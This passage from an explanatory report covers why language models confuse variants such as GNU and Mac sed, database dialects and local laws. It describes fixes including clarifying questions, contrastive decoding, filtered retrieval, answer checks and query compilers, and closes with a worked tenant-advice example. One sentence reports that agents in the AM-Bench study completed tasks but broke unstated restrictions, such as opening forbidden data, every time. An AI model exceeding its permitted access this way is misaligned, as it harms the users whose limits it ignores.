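| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 |

On the software tasks, no model asked about more than 37% of the missing details. When Claude could read the task but not explore the database, the share of details it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent may therefore not discover that the variant matters until it has started work, so one round of questions at the beginning isn't enough.

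*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, in four *harnesses*, the programs that connect a model to its tools. When a task was incomplete or ambiguous, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth. The harness affected this rate more than the model did, which suggests developers can make agents ask more often without changing the model.

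Nobody answered these questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved. For every run in which an agent asked, they substituted the same agent's average result on that task with full information. When details of the inputs or environment were missing, this raised the success rate from 19.4% to 29.1%, still far below the 76.5% with full information. When the prompt omitted restrictions, such as which data the agent must not open, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks but broke the unstated rules every time. An agent that doesn't notice a gap has no reason to ask about it, and default errors can happen in the same way.

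Neither benchmark specifically tested questions about variants. Trinh and colleagues also chose details that an agent could hardly guess, whereas a guess of the common variant is often correct.

A badly chosen question wastes the user's time and can also make the model's answer worse. *LexPilot* (2026) had three models predict the outcomes of 432 Chinese civil disputes from incomplete descriptions. All three did better when the questions recovered the missing facts, but when the questions missed those facts, the models did worse than with no questions.

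Telling a model to ask when necessary may not work. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. Their training method rewards a model for asking only when the request is ambiguous, and for asking questions whose answers make the correct response more likely. If the reply "macOS" raises the probability of the right command from 0.3 to 0.9, the reward for the question is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the reply leaves the probability at 0.3, the reward is zero.

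*InfoGatherer* (2026) describes a system for law and medicine that uses documents to decide what to ask. It retrieves texts, works out which facts the possible answers depend on, and asks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most. It answers once its confidence in one possibility passes a set level, and declines if it runs out of turns first. On medical and bar-exam questions, it was more accurate than other methods and needed fewer turns. If the retrieved texts showed that the answer depended on the jurisdiction, such a system should ask for the jurisdiction early.

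### Making the model use a stated cue

An override error needs a different remedy, because the user has already stated the variant. Zhang and colleagues, who described knowledge overshadowing, also developed a remedy called CoDA. It is a form of *contrastive decoding*, which compares a model's probabilities under two conditions. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and record the probability of each possible next token.
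2. Mask some words in the prompt, such as "on macOS", and run the model again. CoDA tries different words and uses the change in the probabilities to find the ones the model is overlooking.
3. Discard any token whose probability is less than 1% of the top token's, so that the method doesn't promote nonsense.
4. Subtract each remaining token's log probability with the words masked from its log probability with the full prompt, and choose the token with the highest result.

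CoDA adjusts the subtraction for tokens that pass the 1% test only with the full prompt.

In the earlier example, the GNU form was 50 times more common and the cue favored the Mac form by 20:1. The model therefore gave the GNU form a probability of 71% with the cue and 98% without it. Suppose the software already knows that "on macOS" is the cue to mask:

| Next part of the command | Log probability, full prompt | Log probability, cue masked | Difference |
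|---|---|---|---|
| GNU: the editing script | −0.34 | −0.02 | −0.32 |
| Mac: the empty quotes | −1.25 | −3.93 | 2.68 |

The Mac form now scores higher because subtracting has canceled the 50:1 frequency ratio. The two differences are 3.0 apart, which is the natural logarithm of 20, the strength of the cue.

This cancellation can also do harm, because frequency is useful evidence when the cue is weak. Suppose masking "on my new laptop" lowers the probability of the Mac form only from 3% to 2%. The subtraction selects the Mac form because those words made it slightly more likely, even though the model gave the GNU form a probability of 97%. The method therefore depends on masking the right words.

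Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two small models from 2023. The percentages of correct answers with greedy decoding and with CoDA were:

| Test | Llama, greedy | Llama, CoDA | Mistral, greedy | Mistral, CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times of invented events | 41.4 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
| Synthetic statements | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |
| Proverbs with a changed ending | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |
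| Passages that contradict a learned fact | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |

CoDA helped on every test, but the models still failed on at least a third of the items. It helped less as the imbalance grew, so it may be weakest for the rarest variants. Having a model generate several answers and choose the most consistent one lowered accuracy on the first two tests.

These are old models, and none of the tests involved real variants such as GNU and BSD sed. The method also requires a second run of the model and access to its token probabilities, so it is mainly an option for developers who run open models themselves.

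### Supplying the missing rule

If a model never learned a rule, the system can put the relevant manual page, statute or documentation into the prompt. In the study of Python library changes by Ashik and colleagues, this helped more than any other change to the prompt. Adding the documentation to a short description of each library change raised average adoption from about 75% to 93%.

Programs that used the new function didn't always work. Of the programs that adopted a change, 42.6% ran without an error when the prompt had only the short description, and 66.4% did when it included the documentation. Telling the models to reason first hardly helped, but also having them check their drafts against the documentation raised the share to about 74%. The check had little effect on whether they adopted the change.

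Even with this help, the models returned to what they had learned during training in 2% to 12% of attempts, as estimated earlier. They sometimes ignored the documentation without returning to the old version. When they failed to adopt a completely new function, they invented a nonexistent one in 63% of cases. None of the models was recent, so current ones may do better.

Supplied documents therefore compete with learned habits, much as a cue does. A model could have trouble following the manual page for the Mac's sed because nearly everything on it matches GNU sed. A short note that `-i` needs a separate suffix might work better than the whole page, although Ashik and colleagues didn't test this.

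### When the search returns the wrong variant

Most systems find documents by *retrieval*. They convert the request and each document into embeddings, then add to the prompt the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the request's. The GNU and Mac manuals describe in-place editing in similar words, so their embeddings will be close together. If a collection has 98 GNU pages and two Mac pages on the subject, and the search can't distinguish them, there is a 90% chance that a search returning five pages will include none about the Mac. The model then receives the GNU rule as apparently reliable evidence.

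One solution is to train the search system to tell lookalikes apart. In *CrackSQL*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025) worked on the search model of a tool that translates queries between databases. They trained it to match functions that do the same job in different databases, and to separate functions that look alike but do different jobs.

A simpler solution is to label every document with its variant and filter by label before searching. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend that legal AI systems search by jurisdiction and date, and record details such as the type of source and the rank of the court. The labels need to show where each law applies, because a filter that kept only laws passed in Edinburgh would miss the many laws passed in London that also apply in Scotland.

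*Dial* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) organizes database manuals by target system and by what a user might want to do. A manual explains `TIMESTAMPDIFF`, for example, but a user asks for somebody's age, so Dial looks up the function that calculates an age in the chosen database. Across six databases, it was about 10% more accurate than the best comparable method, though this gain also reflects its planning and checking steps.

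Testing for this kind of retrieval error requires questions whose answers differ between variants. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an audit of legal research tools, included 20 questions about points on which an American district court's local rules differ from the federal rules. A developer can test a search system the same way, recording which jurisdiction each returned document came from and whether the final answer was right.

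### Checking the answer

The most direct way to check code is to run it on a system that matches the user's, because the GNU command that fails on the user's Mac would work in a Linux test environment. When a database query fails, Dial uses the error message to look up the rule that the query broke, then repairs the query.

Code that runs can still be wrong. In preliminary tests on MySQL and PostgreSQL, Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that 38% to 62% of the output of ExeSQL, the model trained on generated queries, ran but didn't do what the user had asked. A repair can introduce the same problem, for example by deleting a condition that caused an error. So Dial compares each repaired query with a plan of what the user wanted.

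Taranukhin and Shwartz propose checking whether a cited legal source exists, applies in the user's jurisdiction, was in force on the relevant date, has the legal status the answer gives it, and supports the claim. Software can look up jurisdiction and dates in an official register, but deciding whether a provision supports a claim takes judgment. A second model can suggest an answer, but it may share the first model's bias, so Taranukhin and Shwartz want experts to confirm the second model's answer on high-risk claims.

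They also count a blanket refusal as a failure when part of the question has a safe answer. Suppose a tenant asks how many days they have to file a claim over broken heating but doesn't say where they live. Before giving a deadline, a good answer explains how to request repairs, then asks where the tenant lives and when they notified the landlord.

### Letting a compiler choose the variant

Another approach is to take the choice of variant away from the model. Royer and colleagues tested a method in which the model describes a database query as a tree of operations, such as reading a table, filtering its rows and sorting the result. A compiler, an ordinary program with fixed rules, then writes the query for the target database. For example, if the model specifies that the query needs the year from a date, the compiler uses `strftime` for SQLite or `toYear` for ClickHouse.

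This removed most of the drop in accuracy on a model's worst database. To test the compiler separately, Royer and colleagues converted correct SQLite queries into plans, then compiled the plans into queries for each of four databases. Between 94% and 97% of the compiled queries gave an equivalent result. Most failures came from mistakes in the original queries or from differences in how databases handle data types.

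The approach has several limits:

- Models with fewer than about 68 billion parameters struggled to write plans from instructions alone. Their scores on their worst database were 19 to 29 points lower than when they wrote SQL directly.
- Larger models still lost a few points on SQLite itself, so the method may not suit a company that uses only one database. Some of their plans weren't valid JSON, the format that the compiler reads.
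- The compiler supports only four databases, and somebody has to write and maintain the rules for each new one.

Training largely solved the problem for one small model. Ministral 3-8B scored 15.7% on SQLite when it wrote plans from instructions. After training on plans, it scored 64.5%, compared with 61.2% after the same amount of training on SQL.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues object that neutral forms often overlook the target database's special requirements. PostgreSQL, for example, restricts how a query can sort results after removing duplicates, while SQLite doesn't. Royer and colleagues' compiler handles many such differences, but only those its developers anticipated.

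The same idea could work for medical units. A model could give blood glucose in one standard unit, and software could convert it to the unit used in the patient's country. It wouldn't work for most legal questions, because no program can take a neutral description of a dispute and work out how the law of a particular place applies to it.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an advice service on a small island uses a model to answer tenants' questions. The island's housing law resembles the mainland's, but there is far more text about the mainland. Tenants have 21 days to challenge a rent increase on the island and 28 on the mainland. A tenant asks, "My landlord is putting my rent up. How long do I have to object?"

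Before the conversation starts, the user fills in a short form with the home's location and the date the landlord gave notice. The software puts both details into every prompt because models can drift toward the common variant during a conversation. The software also tells the model to use only the supplied documents and to say so if they don't contain the rule.

**Retrieval.** The collection contains the island's statutes, regulations and tribunal decisions, and any mainland laws that apply there. Each document has a jurisdiction and the dates it was in force, and the software filters by both before searching. For a notice from March, the software should give the model the law as it stood in March, even if the law changed in June. If the search finds nothing, the software shouldn't go on to search other mainland laws, because the model might present one of them as the island's.

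**Checks.** The model lists every claim that could change what the tenant does, with a source for each. Software looks up the sources in the island's official register to confirm that they exist and were in force. It also compares the answer with a local lawyer's list of points on which the island and the mainland differ, and blocks the answer if it gives 28 days. This comparison tests directly for substitution and takes little compute, but it covers only the differences on the list.

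The service logs the prompt, the retrieved documents, the claims and sources, the results of the checks, and any later correction. If the answer is wrong because the search returned the mainland statute, the search needs fixing. If the model had the island statute and still wrote 28 days, it made an override error. Reviewers can sort errors with the categories that Yang and colleagues used to write wrong options for their legal test, which include confused jurisdictions, swapped rules, overgeneralization and incorrect citations. They should also check whether the model asked needless questions. *LHAW* (2026) flags questions that repeat an earlier one or ask for something already in the prompt, and *Asking What Matters* (2026) separately counts questions that the available information can't answer.

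Taranukhin and Shwartz classify claims about deadlines, eligibility and the loss of housing as high risk. The service passes a question involving such a claim to an adviser if a check fails, the sources conflict or the search finds nothing. Meanwhile, it can tell the tenant what it has confirmed, such as how to write to the landlord.

The service also needs enough advisers to review the answers that the checks flag. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers a month, 300 of them on points where the two laws differ, and the model substitutes mainland law in 20% of those 300, making 60 answers wrong. If the checks catch 90% of the wrong answers and wrongly flag 5% of the other 940, advisers have to review 101 answers a month (54 substitutions and 47 false alarms), and six substitutions still reach tenants. Since any of those six could contain a wrong deadline, an adviser should confirm every deadline before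 the tenant relies on it, even if the checks found no problem.
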